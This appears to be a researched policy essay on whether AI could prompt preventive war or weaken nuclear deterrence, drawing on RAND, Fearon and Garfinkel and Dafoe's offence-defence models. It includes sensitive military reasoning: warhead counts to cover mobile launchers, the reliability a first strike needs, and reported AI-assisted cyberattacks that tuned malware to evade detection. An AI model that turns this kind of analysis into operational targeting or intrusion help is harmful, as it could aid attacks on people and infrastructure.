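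None of the countries that were attacked had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's dispute with China in 1969 is a closer parallel to an attack on American or Chinese AI, because China had tested its first nuclear bomb five years earlier. After the two armies fought on their border, Soviet officials asked how the United States would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites, but the Soviet Union did not carry one out.

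Preventive attacks have also had mixed results. After Israel bombed Osirak, Iraq began a larger and more secret programme. Inspectors discovered its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. After the strikes on Iran in June 2025, inspectors could no longer account for its stock of highly enriched uranium, and the United States carried out further military operations in Iran in 2026. A state that attacks to stop a rival's rise may only delay it and have to attack again.

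Protecting a programme from attack can make an attack more likely in the short run. Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant under a mountain, and Israeli ministers warned for years that they would soon be unable to stop the programme by force. Moving data centres underground or spreading them out would make an attack on them less useful once the work was finished, but a rival might be tempted to attack before then.

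### When an attack over AI would be most likely

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether AGI could lead to such attacks. They set out several variables that affect the risk, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes from the version that RAND published:

- **The expected shift in power.** An attack is more tempting if the shift would be large and fast, and if whoever gets AGI first would keep the advantage.
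- **How well an attack would work.** Bombing or sabotage is worth little if the rival can soon rebuild.
- **What an attack would cost.** The costs include retaliation and the danger that a limited strike becomes a general war.
- **Whether conflict seems inevitable.** A government that expects to fight its rival anyway, or to face extreme demands from it later, has less to gain by waiting.

The first and third variables are the two sides of Powell's condition. The condition omits the second because, in the simple model, the winner of a war gets everything and the loser's rise ends. A real strike on a few data centres might only delay a rival by months, and the attacker would then suffer the losses of fighting and still end up weaker. It could therefore take a larger expected shift in power to prompt a limited strike than a decisive war, unless the strike also involved much smaller losses for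 the attacker.

Britain's behaviour before the Second World War illustrates the fourth variable. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted, so uncertainty about his aims was not why it went to war in 1939. A few days before the war began, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east. American and Chinese leaders have shown no comparable certainty about each other's aims, and much of the risk may depend on whether they become that certain.

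Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. In both versions, a state seems more likely to attack in order to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

A leader also faces a decline if its rival is about to catch up, although discussions of preventive war usually focus on whether the state that is behind will attack. If A has a 0.8 chance of victory and expects it to fall to 0.5, the shift against A is 0.3, well above the threshold of 0.2. A state that already has AGI might also expect smaller losses from an attack and a better chance of success. The follower, by contrast, would have to attack a stronger opponent because of a technology that might never work as feared.

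This finding is a problem for balance-of-power theory, which expects competition to restore equality when one state pulls ahead. Restoring equality is itself a shift in power, which the leading state may want to prevent. The return to equality is therefore unsafe, even though a world in which two states have always been equal may be safe.

The American nuclear monopoly, which lasted from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, is the best historical test of this danger, and it ended peacefully. Some American officers and public figures called for a preventive war, but President Truman publicly rejected the idea in 1950. An attack would have been risky, because the Americans had few bombs at first and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe in response. The Soviet test also came sooner than American leaders expected, so they had not felt the full pressure of an imminent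 shift. Even so, the atomic monopoly did not lead to a preventive war, and a monopoly on AGI need not lead to one either.

RAND researchers also think war is unlikely. Their article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* describes six ways AI could cause a major war, but its title adds that it probably won't. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that there is a significant risk of war in the period before one state develops superintelligence. These views may be closer than they sound, because a risk of a few per cent is low enough for "probably won't", but most people would call it significant if the war could turn nuclear.

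No state has ever attacked another over AGI, so all of this work is based on reasoning, scenarios and models. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, treats the race as a series of games between states. The possibility of "wonder weapons" or a preemptive strike makes the race less stable. When Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse or the spread of AGI to more states, cooperation to prevent proliferation becomes possible. Such a model can show which assumptions produce a strike, but not how likely those assumptions are to be true. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that in the wider debate, too, researchers have hardly tested the claim that AI will destabilise deterrence.

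### What leaders believe

In all of these models, a preventive attack depends on the shift in power that leaders expect. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller distinguishes strategic reality from strategic perception, since a government might attack out of a mistaken fear of what AGI would let its rival do.

The example with costs of 0.1 each shows roughly how strong such a fear has to be. Suppose A and B are equal and B thinks A might achieve a breakthrough that would raise A's chance of victory to 0.8. The shift B expects is 0.3 times the probability of the breakthrough, so it exceeds the combined costs of 0.2 only if that probability is more than two-thirds. If B thinks the breakthrough would make A certain to win, the required probability falls to 40%. If war would cost each side 0.25 instead of 0.1, B would not have enough reason to attack even if it were certain that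 A would achieve such a breakthrough.

Doubt can also lead a government to wait for more evidence, if it could still act later. But if the breakthrough could happen suddenly or in secret, the government may feel that it has to decide early. *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a notice of a RAND paper on how states might respond to an AGI race, likewise suggests that uncertainty can strengthen or weaken the pressure for preventive action.

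Burdette and Demelash think the risk of attack is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage. Clark calls this a trap for people who advise governments about AI, because telling leaders how powerful it may become could make them more likely to attack. He still finds the case for informing them more natural, though not conclusive. Leaders are likely to hear about AI's progress from companies, the press and their own intelligence services, so an adviser who said nothing would probably not keep them from forming strong beliefs, and would lose the chance to explain the downsides of an attack and the limits of what it could achieve.

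Mueller describes three ways to avert an attack on an AGI programme, each of which changes a different part of B's calculation. The first is denial, which includes hardening or hiding facilities to make an attack less likely to succeed. Burdette and Demelash also favour denial and suggest dispersed data centres with spare capacity, so that AGI development doesn't depend on a few vulnerable sites. The second is the threat of punishment, which works poorly against covert cyberattacks, sabotage or assassination because the victim may be unable to prove who was responsible. The third is reassurance through transparency or shared technology, which makes waiting more attractive.

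These methods can interfere with one another. If A hides its data centres, they become harder to bomb, but B also finds it harder to check A's promises of restraint. If B can no longer see how much progress A has made, it may assume that its worst-case estimate is right.

### Why military power may shift slowly

A preventive attack is much less likely if AI changes military power gradually. Burdette and Demelash think a state has less reason to attack if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, because it has time to catch up and is less afraid of permanent inferiority. In the invented example, if strength doubled every five years, a six-month delay would give A a 0.52 chance of victory, which is too small an advantage for any government to start a war over.

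Armed forces have usually been slow to adopt new technology in peacetime. The Republic of Agora (2025) argues that new ways of fighting threaten existing weapons programmes and the military communities built around them. Armed forces learn much faster in war, but often through defeats. The US Department of Defense also cannot yet predict the effects of AI well enough to rely on it in sensitive decisions. A commander may have good reason not to use a powerful system if nobody can say how it will behave in battle or whether its use would comply with the laws of war.

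The first state to use a new weapon has not always kept its advantage. Britain's HMS *Dreadnought*, which entered service in 1906, was so much better than older battleships that it made most of Britain's own fleet obsolete. Germany had its first comparable ship about three years later. Britain was also the first to use tanks, in 1916, but Germany used them better in 1940. In both cases the follower could learn from the leader.

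AI could shift power faster than battleships did, because a model can be copied in minutes, while a battleship takes years to build. But a state must still train people to use the model, rewrite its operational plans and produce drones and missiles. Cyber operations are the most likely exception, since an attacker can exploit a newly discovered software flaw almost at once. Even there, defenders can repair the flaw once they know about it, and a state would need to cripple much more than a few networks to shift power nearly as much as in these examples.

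Slow adoption is reassuring only if both sides are slow. Suppose military strength doubles every four years and one army takes four years longer than its rival to learn how to use AI. The faster army would then be twice as strong, and its chance of victory would rise from 0.5 to 0.67, even if the two countries had identical models throughout. That shift of 0.17 is still below the threshold of 0.2, and it would take years, which gives the slower side time to reform. But comparing American and Chinese models would not reveal the delay.

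Armies could also start adopting AI much faster once fighting starts. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, both Russia and Ukraine began using cheap drones in huge numbers within a few years, far faster than most armies had bought drones in peacetime. A state whose army had been slow to adopt AI might therefore catch up, or fall much further behind, during a war that began for other reasons. A rival that expected this could not rely on the peacetime pace of change to judge how much time it had.

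## Whether AI can destroy a rival's ability to retaliate

Nuclear retaliation would do so much damage that a lead in conventional military strength is worth little against a nuclear power. If AI let one state destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them, the damage that state could expect from a war would fall towards that of a conventional war. Shifts in power that are now too small to provoke a preventive attack could then provoke one.

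James Fearon uses North Korea to show how nuclear weapons protect a weak state in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution* (2025), his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, it would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally, but today its arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares great-power conflict before 1945 to a wrestling match, in which size and strength matter most. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and a weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome.

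In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy describe three ways to take away a rival's second-strike capability. An attacker could destroy the weapons, cut the communications that carry the order to fire, or shoot down the missiles after launch. It would probably try all three at once.

### How reliable a first strike would have to be

Suppose a country has 20 hidden missile launchers and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker has only about a 36% chance of destroying all 20, and about a 64% chance of leaving at least one intact. To raise the chance of destroying them all to 99%, the attacker would need about a 99.95% chance of destroying each launcher.

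The outcomes probably wouldn't be independent, because one wrong assumption by the attacker about how crews hide could leave many launchers intact. In the extreme case, the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying all 20 launchers and a 5% chance of destroying none. On average one launcher survives, the same as if the outcomes were independent.

How sure would a government need to be? *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper about the race to AGI, gives a formula for the nuclear case. Let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the rival, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the cost of attacking. Striking pays only if the prize is worth more than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. If attacking costs 1 and retaliation costs 100, the results are:

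| Chance that the strike disarms the rival | Value the prize must exceed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 102 |
| 90% | 12.2 |
| 99% | 2.0 |
| 99.9% | 1.1 |

Even with a 90% chance of success, the prize must be worth at least about an eighth of the damage from nuclear retaliation for a first strike to be worthwhile. Probably no ordinary dispute is worth that much, though a leader might think permanent dominance is. The formula also assumes that waiting is safe, but it may not be if the rival can strike first too.

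### Finding submarines

Missile submarines are usually the hardest part of an arsenal to destroy. Radar barely works through seawater, and a submarine makes little noise compared with the ocean. According to Winter-Levy, nuclear submarines are so hard to hear that they sometimes collide with each other. One submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so an attacker would have to find every submarine at sea and sink them all at nearly the same time.

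AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from many sensors. Sonar picks up sound, magnetic detectors respond to a steel hull, and satellite radar can sometimes show the slight wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, proposes adding satellites that fire laser pulses, which could detect submarines up to 200 metres deep in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine.

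Other researchers are much more doubtful. Sanchez, in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics. He found that only AI processing of passive sonar, which listens without sending a pulse, offers a real but incremental improvement. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that underwater drones are small, have little power and can't easily communicate, so they would struggle to track submarines in real time. Better software would not remove those limits, although AI might eventually help engineers design better batteries and sensors.

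The defender can jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. It can also use the same technology as the attacker. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick 2025) notes that undersea sensors and autonomous vehicles can protect missile submarines from attackers. This should help Russia and China most, because their submarines generally stay closer to home. Fearon passes on a suggestion that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, countries could move their missile submarines into large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy vessels could not follow. But satellites could still watch a lake, which is a far smaller area to search than an ocean.

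A defender may also be slow to notice that its forces are exposed. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines than most people realise, partly because the submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Although Winter-Levy says this never came close to allowing a disarming strike, the Soviet Union left part of its deterrent exposed for years.

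### Finding mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks. Crews hide them under netting, under bridges and in tunnels, and can move them at night or under cloud. The United States probably has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and AI is good at searching large amounts of data for patterns.

Bracken (2026) argues in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* that AI, combined with drones, phone hacking and sensors in space, can already track moving targets, including submarines and many missiles. He compares this to American car insurers' phone apps, which can record a driver's speed, route and number of left turns. Drivers install these apps to get a discount, but a missile crew has good reason to leave its phones behind. The comparison is more convincing for political leaders and headquarters staff, because they have to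 communicate.

Even after an attacker finds a launcher, it can move before a weapon arrives. If a launcher can drive at 60 km/h in any direction and a warhead arrives 30 minutes after the last sighting, the launcher could be anywhere within 30 km of where it was seen. If each warhead destroys launchers within 3 km, the attacker needs at least 100 warheads to cover that area. Pimpale describes submarine-launched missiles on low trajectories that could travel 2,000 km in about 10 minutes. That would reduce the radius to 10 km, and about 12 warheads might be enough.

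The defender has cheap ways to make such an attack harder. If its launchers drove 50% faster, the attacker would need at least 25 warheads for each launcher instead of 12. Ten convincing decoys for every real launcher would multiply the number of targets by 11. In practice, launchers often have to stay near roads, which makes them easier to destroy than in this example, but a few minutes of delay or a modest increase in speed would still make the attack much harder.

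Launchers are safest when they have left their bases. But if a government sends them out in a crisis, its rival may think that it is preparing to attack.

### Cutting off the order to retaliate

An attacker would not have to find every weapon immediately if it could stop the crews from receiving orders. The American nuclear command system consists of more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars and airborne command posts. Some countries' command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, where even a direct nuclear hit might not destroy them. AI can't do much to help an attacker destroy bunkers that deep, so cyberattack is the more plausible danger. Rendall and colleagues count it among the new threats that AI could pose to nuclear command. Pimpale thinks an attacker probably couldn't hack early-warning systems outright, but might use software flaws found by AI to confuse or delay the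 people who rely on them.

A delay would help the attacker only if it used the time to destroy the weapons. Fearon expects any damage to communications to be temporary, and expects states to isolate their nuclear networks more thoroughly from other computers if the threat grew. States could also protect radio messages with printed tables of random codes. If they never reuse the codes, the secrecy of the messages doesn't depend on a mathematical problem that a better AI might solve.

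Attackers also have no safe way to rehearse a cyberattack on a nuclear command system. If the defender discovered the malware, it might conclude that a first strike had begun. An attacker could practise on a model of the network, but the model would be only as good as the attacker's knowledge of some of the most secret systems in the world.

Even a successful attack on a country's leadership might not prevent retaliation. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander would open after concluding that a nuclear attack had destroyed the country. The Soviet "dead hand" system had a similar purpose. These arrangements make an attack on the leadership less useful, but they move the decision to fire further from elected or accountable leaders.

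### Stopping the missiles that survive

Missile defences have to detect a launch, track warheads moving at about 20 times the speed of sound, and destroy them in less than 30 minutes. AI could improve the tracking and help distinguish real warheads from decoys. But training it to tell them apart requires reliable data about enemy decoys, and the enemy can spoil that data by changing how its decoys behave in tests.

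Interceptors in orbit could hit a missile soon after launch, before it releases its decoys. But missiles could come from almost anywhere, and at any given moment most of the interceptors would be too far away to reach them in time. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors to reliably destroy a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile.

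A defence doesn't have to stop a whole arsenal if a first strike has already destroyed most of it. Suppose each of the 20 launchers carries one missile with one warhead, and defences stop 80% of the missiles that survive. Each missile's chance of getting through falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance that at least one gets through falls from 64% to 18%, so a rival may fear even an imperfect defence. But with 300 missiles instead of 20, the chance that at least one gets through is about 95%, and on average three do.

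Pimpale thinks AI could make defence cheap enough to counter a large missile arsenal. In one illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, which makes defence unaffordable. If AI cuts the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles stay at $1 million, defence becomes cheaper than attack. That would take a hundredfold reduction, but Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold fall in the cost of military hardware by the mid-2030s. After a tenfold fall, an interceptor would cost as much as a missile, and the rival could still add cheap decoys.

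The company accounts Pimpale cites also suggest that a tenfold fall in costs would be difficult. Research, development and administration make up roughly half to 70% of spending at the rocket companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. If AI did all of that work for free, their costs would fall by a factor of two or three. Any further fall would have to come from cheaper production and parts. Pimpale replies that engineering and testing also account for most of the price of many parts. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

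### Why retaliation may survive even very capable AI

Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to end mutual vulnerability, because a disarming strike involves thousands of steps that all have to work the first time. A government can't practise by attacking every submarine and launcher at once, so it can't learn how often the plan would fail. Lalwani makes the same point with an imagined adviser who tells the American president that an AI has located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100% certainty. If the president acted on that claim and it was wrong, the United States could lose several cities.

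This argument is strong partly because it applies even if AI is good at the task. An AI might produce a plan that would work and still be unable to prove it to the people who must approve it. But leaders could come to trust such a system if it had been right about conventional targets in earlier wars, even though that record would be little evidence that it was right about submarines.

Fearon draws on Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which argues that a defender can make the search as hard as it likes with decoys and other deception. AI would probably help the defender do this, for example by designing more convincing decoys or planning movements that mislead an enemy's software. A commander could even choose routes by tossing a coin in private, which would leave the attacker's AI with no pattern to learn.

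Geist also claims that combining all the sensor data needed for a complete first strike may be more than any computer can do. This argument is weaker, because a problem that is intractable in general can still be solvable in the cases that matter. Missing information is harder to overcome, because no computer can recover what the sensors never recorded.

If missile defence became nearly perfect, nuclear powers could turn to other means of delivery. Fearon suggests underwater drones released near ports, or small bombs smuggled into the enemy's country in advance, much as criminals smuggle drugs. In 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields. Such methods might preserve deterrence fairly cheaply, but hiding a nuclear bomb in a foreign city would be very dangerous, because thieves might find it or its discovery might start a war.

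### How much time the defender would have

These countermeasures work only if the defender can put them in place before an attack. Netting and decoys might take months, but submarines take much longer. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that work on the first of the US Navy's new Columbia-class missile submarines formally began in 2020 and is due to finish in 2031. If AI exposed a weakness that only a new submarine design could fix, the United States might remain vulnerable for a decade.

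The attacker would need time as well. Thousands of satellites and interceptors would be visible long before they were ready, and the US government's optimistic estimate for building Golden Dome, its planned national missile defence system, is three years. A breakthrough in software would give the defender much less warning. If a state had already collected the data needed to locate its rival's launchers, a better model might find them overnight.

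*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that the United States probably could not disarm China even if it reached AGI first, because China has its own AI industry and could keep improving its defences. Russia is more vulnerable in the long run, according to the post, and smaller nuclear powers are more vulnerable still. The reasoning is speculative, but it fits the rest of the evidence. Even with weaker AI, a defender only needs to hide its nuclear forces well enough that the attacker can't be confident of destroying them.

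Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, are more worried. They fear that swarms of autonomous weapons could quickly knock out command centres or the nuclear weapons themselves, and that AI-based intelligence could reveal where warheads, missiles and submarines are. They add that using AI in military decisions might make escalation more likely.

Yet Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner of a race could dominate everyone else. The winner might need a very large lead, and rivals could keep closing the gap by stealing its models. Their concern is therefore partly compatible with Fearon's argument. Deterrence could become less stable if governments feared a disarming strike, even if nobody could carry one out.

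### When both sides can find each other's weapons

If two states become better at finding each other's weapons at the same pace, they remain equal, but each may become able to disarm the other. Suppose a government has nothing to gain from war and cares only about avoiding damage. As before, it loses 1 if it strikes first, plus another 100 if the strike fails. If its rival strikes first, it loses 100.

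If this government strikes first with a 90% chance of disarming the rival, it loses 11 on average. If it waits, its average loss is 100 times the probability that the rival is about to attack. It therefore does better to strike if that probability is above 11%. If its strike had only a 50% chance of success, the probability would have to be above 51%. If its strike had no chance of success, attacking first would never make sense.

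The rival can make the same calculation. Each government knows that the other is making it, which gives both more reason to expect an attack. Equal strength does not break this cycle. A one-sided advantage could be less dangerous in a crisis, because the weaker state cannot disarm its rival by attacking and the stronger one has less to fear from waiting. But the stronger state might use its advantage to make demands that cause a crisis.

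No state today is known to have close to a 90% chance of disarming a major nuclear power. Fearon thinks leaders are unlikely to plan such an attack even if their chances improve, and that the greater risk comes from mutual fear during a crisis or the early stages of a war. If methods of hiding nuclear forces improve as fast as methods of finding them, equal progress by two rivals could leave both as safe as before.

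Experts are taking the possibility seriously. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarises a February 2026 roundtable attended by more than 60 people, warns that AI might weaken some countries' ability to retaliate and push them to use their weapons before they lose them. It does not estimate how likely this is. Horowitz says there is still too little evidence to settle the question, and thinks that much depends on how confident states are in their second-strike capability. More confident states have less reason to take dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear forces.

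### Nuclear forces in 2026

Governments are already strengthening their nuclear forces, mostly for reasons that have little to do with AI. With New START gone, no treaty limits American or Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Perry World House reports that China tested a missile over the Pacific in July, only two years after its previous test there. In March, President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would enlarge its arsenal. Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) adds that the United States, China and Russia are all upgrading their nuclear forces while bringing AI into their conventional forces and nuclear command systems.

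China's nuclear build-up looks smaller if one counts only the warheads that could get through after an American first strike. Suppose such a strike could destroy 95% of China's warheads and American defences could stop 80% of the rest. Two of the roughly 200 warheads China had in 2020 would get through, compared with six of the 600 it has now and ten of the 1,000 it may have by 2030. A Chinese planner who feared better American sensors and defences could see 1,000 warheads as a modest precaution, while an American planner would see an arsenal five times its 2020 size.

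Golden Dome, the missile defense system President Trump announced in January 2025, could add to this fear. Washington may want it only to protect American cities, but Beijing has to consider how well it would stop the Chinese missiles that survived an American first strike. Zatsepina (2026) argues in *Waltzing into uncertainty* that competition in military AI intensifies the security dilemma in a similar way, because each side fears falling behind.

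Fearon expects threatened states to restore their ability to retaliate, but he concedes that the arms racing this requires could be dangerous as well as expensive. Russia, for example, has been developing Poseidon in response to American missile defence. Poseidon is an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo that could travel thousands of kilometres and bypass missile defences. Horowitz notes that uncrewed nuclear weapons like this might make retaliation more reliable, but could also be more prone to accidents in a crisis because nobody would be on board to make a judgement.

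## Whether attack or defence gains when both sides grow stronger

If two equal rivals both double their forces, they remain equal, but attacking may become easier or harder for both. The offence-defence balance is how much force an attacker needs, relative to the defender's, to succeed. Scholars have often treated it as a fixed number. In Sean Lynn-Jones's example, a state that has to spend $3 million on an offensive to beat $1 million of defences faces a balance of 3:1. If that ratio never changed, $6 million would be just enough to beat $2 million, and equal growth would make attacking neither easier nor harder.

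Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that the balance between attack and defence changes as both sides grow. In their example, half a wall along a country's border gives little protection because an attacker can go around it, so doubling its length much more than doubles its value. France did not extend the Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 Germany went around it. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France would plausibly have done noticeably better if both countries had spent twice as much.

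"How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?" argues that growth on both sides often helps the attacker at first, because it can exploit gaps in the defence, and later helps the defender, who fills those gaps. AI could take rivals through both stages quickly, because software costs little to copy and drones may become cheap enough to build in enormous numbers.

### Finding flaws in software

A zero-day is a flaw that a program's makers and users do not know about. The United States and Israel used four zero-days in Windows when they attacked Iran's Natanz nuclear site with the Stuxnet program. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, an attacker and a defender search the same software, which contains N flaws. Each unit of effort finds one flaw at random, and the defender repairs whatever it finds. If the attacker's effort is A and the defender's is D, the attacker is left with A × (N − D)/N usable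 flaws.

With 10 flaws and equal effort x, that comes to x(10 − x)/10:

- At x = 1, the attacker finds one flaw, and there is a 10% chance that the defender has already repaired it. The attacker has 0.9 usable flaws on average.
- At x = 5, the attacker finds five, but the defender has repaired half of them, which leaves 2.5.
- At x = 9, the attacker finds nine and the defender has repaired nine-tenths of them, so the average is back to 0.9.
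- At x = 10, the defender has repaired everything and the attacker has nothing.

The effort an attack takes also changes with the defender's effort. To expect to find one usable flaw, the attacker needs 1.1 units of effort when the defender puts in 1, slightly more than the defender. It needs only 2 units when the defender puts in 5, but 10 when the defender puts in 9.

Suppose a country's software contains 10,000 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find 100 of them. If they search independently and the defender fixes what it finds, the attacker can expect to use 99 of its 100. If AI makes both sides ten times better at searching, the attacker can use 900. Both sides would have to become 99 times better than they were at the start before that number fell back to 99. Improvements in AI could therefore be very bad for defenders in the near term and very good for them later, but nobody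 knows how far along this process we are.

In the model, the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, searching never becomes less productive until every flaw is found, and no new flaws appear. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that relaxing the first two assumptions leaves the basic pattern intact. Related discoveries help the defender. If each side finds five of the 10 flaws, the attacker keeps 2.5 on average when the discoveries are unrelated, but only 1 when the defender has found 80% of the attacker's five. Such overlap could well occur if both sides use similar AI tools.

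The assumption about new flaws matters more, because programmers write new code all the time. Suppose they add 10 flaws a year, and each side takes a year on average to find any particular flaw. The attacker finds half of them first and can use each for about another year before the defender finds it, so it has about five usable flaws at any time. If both sides become ten times faster, the attacker still finds half of them first but can use each for only about five weeks. It then has 0.5 usable flaws on average, and at least one about 40% of the time. If users also take a month to install each repair, the average rises to about 0.9, and the attacker has at least one about 60% of the time. Equal progress still helps the defender in this version, but it never makes the software completely safe, and slow repairs reduce the benefit.

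### Breaking through a front line

Garfinkel and Dafoe's second model describes a land invasion. The attacker can strike at any of 10 points along a front, and the defender does not know which. To break through at a point, an attacking force must be more than twice as large as the defending force, and it loses two soldiers for every defender it overcomes. Only one unit of troops can usefully fit at each point, because soldiers in a denser force would obstruct one another and be an easy target for artillery. The defender's best strategy is to spread its troops evenly, and the attacker's is to fill as many points as it can.

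If each side has two units, the defender has 0.2 units at every point. The attacker sends one full unit to each of two points, loses 0.4 units at each, and gets 1.2 units through in total.

| Size of each army | Defenders at each point | Attackers that get through | Share of the attacking army |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 60% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 40% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% |
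| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0% |

Once the defender has five units, a larger army doesn't help the attacker. An attacker with ten units could fill every point on the front and still not break through anywhere. The defender is therefore safe from invasion even without parity, though at lower force levels parity doesn't protect it.

The result depends on how strong the local advantage of defence is and how many places need defending. An old military rule of thumb is that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength at the point of attack. With that ratio, if both sides have 1, 2 or 3 units, then 0.7, 0.8 or 0.3 attacking units get through, respectively, and if both have 4, none do. Having fewer points to defend also helps the defender. With four points instead of ten and the original 2:1 ratio, two units would be enough to stop an equal attacker. This should favour Taiwan, which has few beaches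 where a large army could land, although China could also blockade or bombard the island.

The attacker's early gain in the table is in the number of soldiers who get through, while their share of the attacking army falls from the start. For software, the number is the better measure, since a single flaw may be enough to get into a network. It is less clearly the better measure on land, because a defender with twice the army could also keep twice as many troops in reserve behind the line. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that adding reinforcements does not overturn the basic pattern, but bigger reserves would probably make the early breakthroughs less valuable.

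These simple models also assume that every point on the front is alike, but a much more detailed model by Stephen Biddle and colleagues in 1991, with several dozen variables, produced the same rise and fall in the attacker's advantage as both sides grew. The Normandy landings of 1944 also fit this pattern. The Allies used deception to make Germany spread its troops along the coast, then concentrated on five beaches, where they still suffered several times as many casualties as the defenders. Congestion on one beach suggests they were close to the limit on how many troops they could land. If both armies had been much larger, Germany could have defended every plausible landing site more easily.

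### Missiles and drone swarms

When both sides grow, defenders gain only if they can eventually cover every route an attacker might take. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence can do this. If 100 missiles approach a warship, and the ship fires one interceptor at each with a 90% chance of success, 10 missiles get through. If there are ten times as many missiles and interceptors, 100 get through. To cover every route, the ship would need something like a solid wall of interceptors, which would probably collide with or destroy one another. The same problem affects nuclear missile defence.

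Drone swarms are a more hopeful case for the defender. A defensive drone can hover near a target, coordinate closely with others and attack several enemies in turn, so a large enough swarm might fill the airspace. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this plausible but far from certain. Even if large swarms can do this, growing swarms would probably help attackers first.

### AI and software flaws in 2026

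So far, 2026 looks more like the part of the curve where attackers gain. In March, *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026) reported warnings from three prominent security experts, Kevin Mandia, Morgan Adamski and Alex Stamos, that AI was finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model leaves this problem out because it assumes defenders repair every flaw they find. If repairs are the bottleneck, better searching helps attackers more than defenders.

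In April, Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. In the example with 10 flaws, a head start like this helps the defender a lot. If the defender's effort rises to 5 while the attacker's stays at 1, the attacker has only 0.5 usable flaws, compared with 2.5 when both efforts are 5. But the head start may be short, since leading open-weight models are only months behind in cyber skills. Epoch AI's June review of Mythos Preview found a real jump in its ability to exploit flaws, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Attackers can benefit from being better at exploiting flaws even when the flaws are already known, as long as some users have not installed the fixes.

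*AI can now power every stage of a cyberattack* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that by July researchers had found attackers using AI to identify flaws, generate commands and carry out parts of intrusions. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a November report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes two very different AI-assisted attacks. In June, an attacker had a group of AI agents read security research, turn it into new techniques and test malicious code against different security products until it could avoid detection. In February, an attacker with little skill used commercial AI services in a widespread attack on devices with weak passwords and no second login step.

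The defenders could have stopped the February attack with precautions that have been standard for years. It used no zero-days, so more effort to find flaws would not have helped them. The GAO report also describes defenders using AI to check source code for flaws and to search large amounts of network traffic quickly. It doesn't estimate which side gains more, and a list of incidents cannot settle that question, because successful defences rarely become news.

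Experts disagree about the longer term. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments from the literature that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* argues that AI gives attackers opportunities in the short term but favours defenders in the long term. Its main reason, which differs from Garfinkel and Dafoe's, is that AI agents can break into systems far faster than people, but working at that speed is almost sure to alert the victim. An attacker who wants a particular system for a particular purpose needs stealth and deception, and using people to supply them means giving up the speed.

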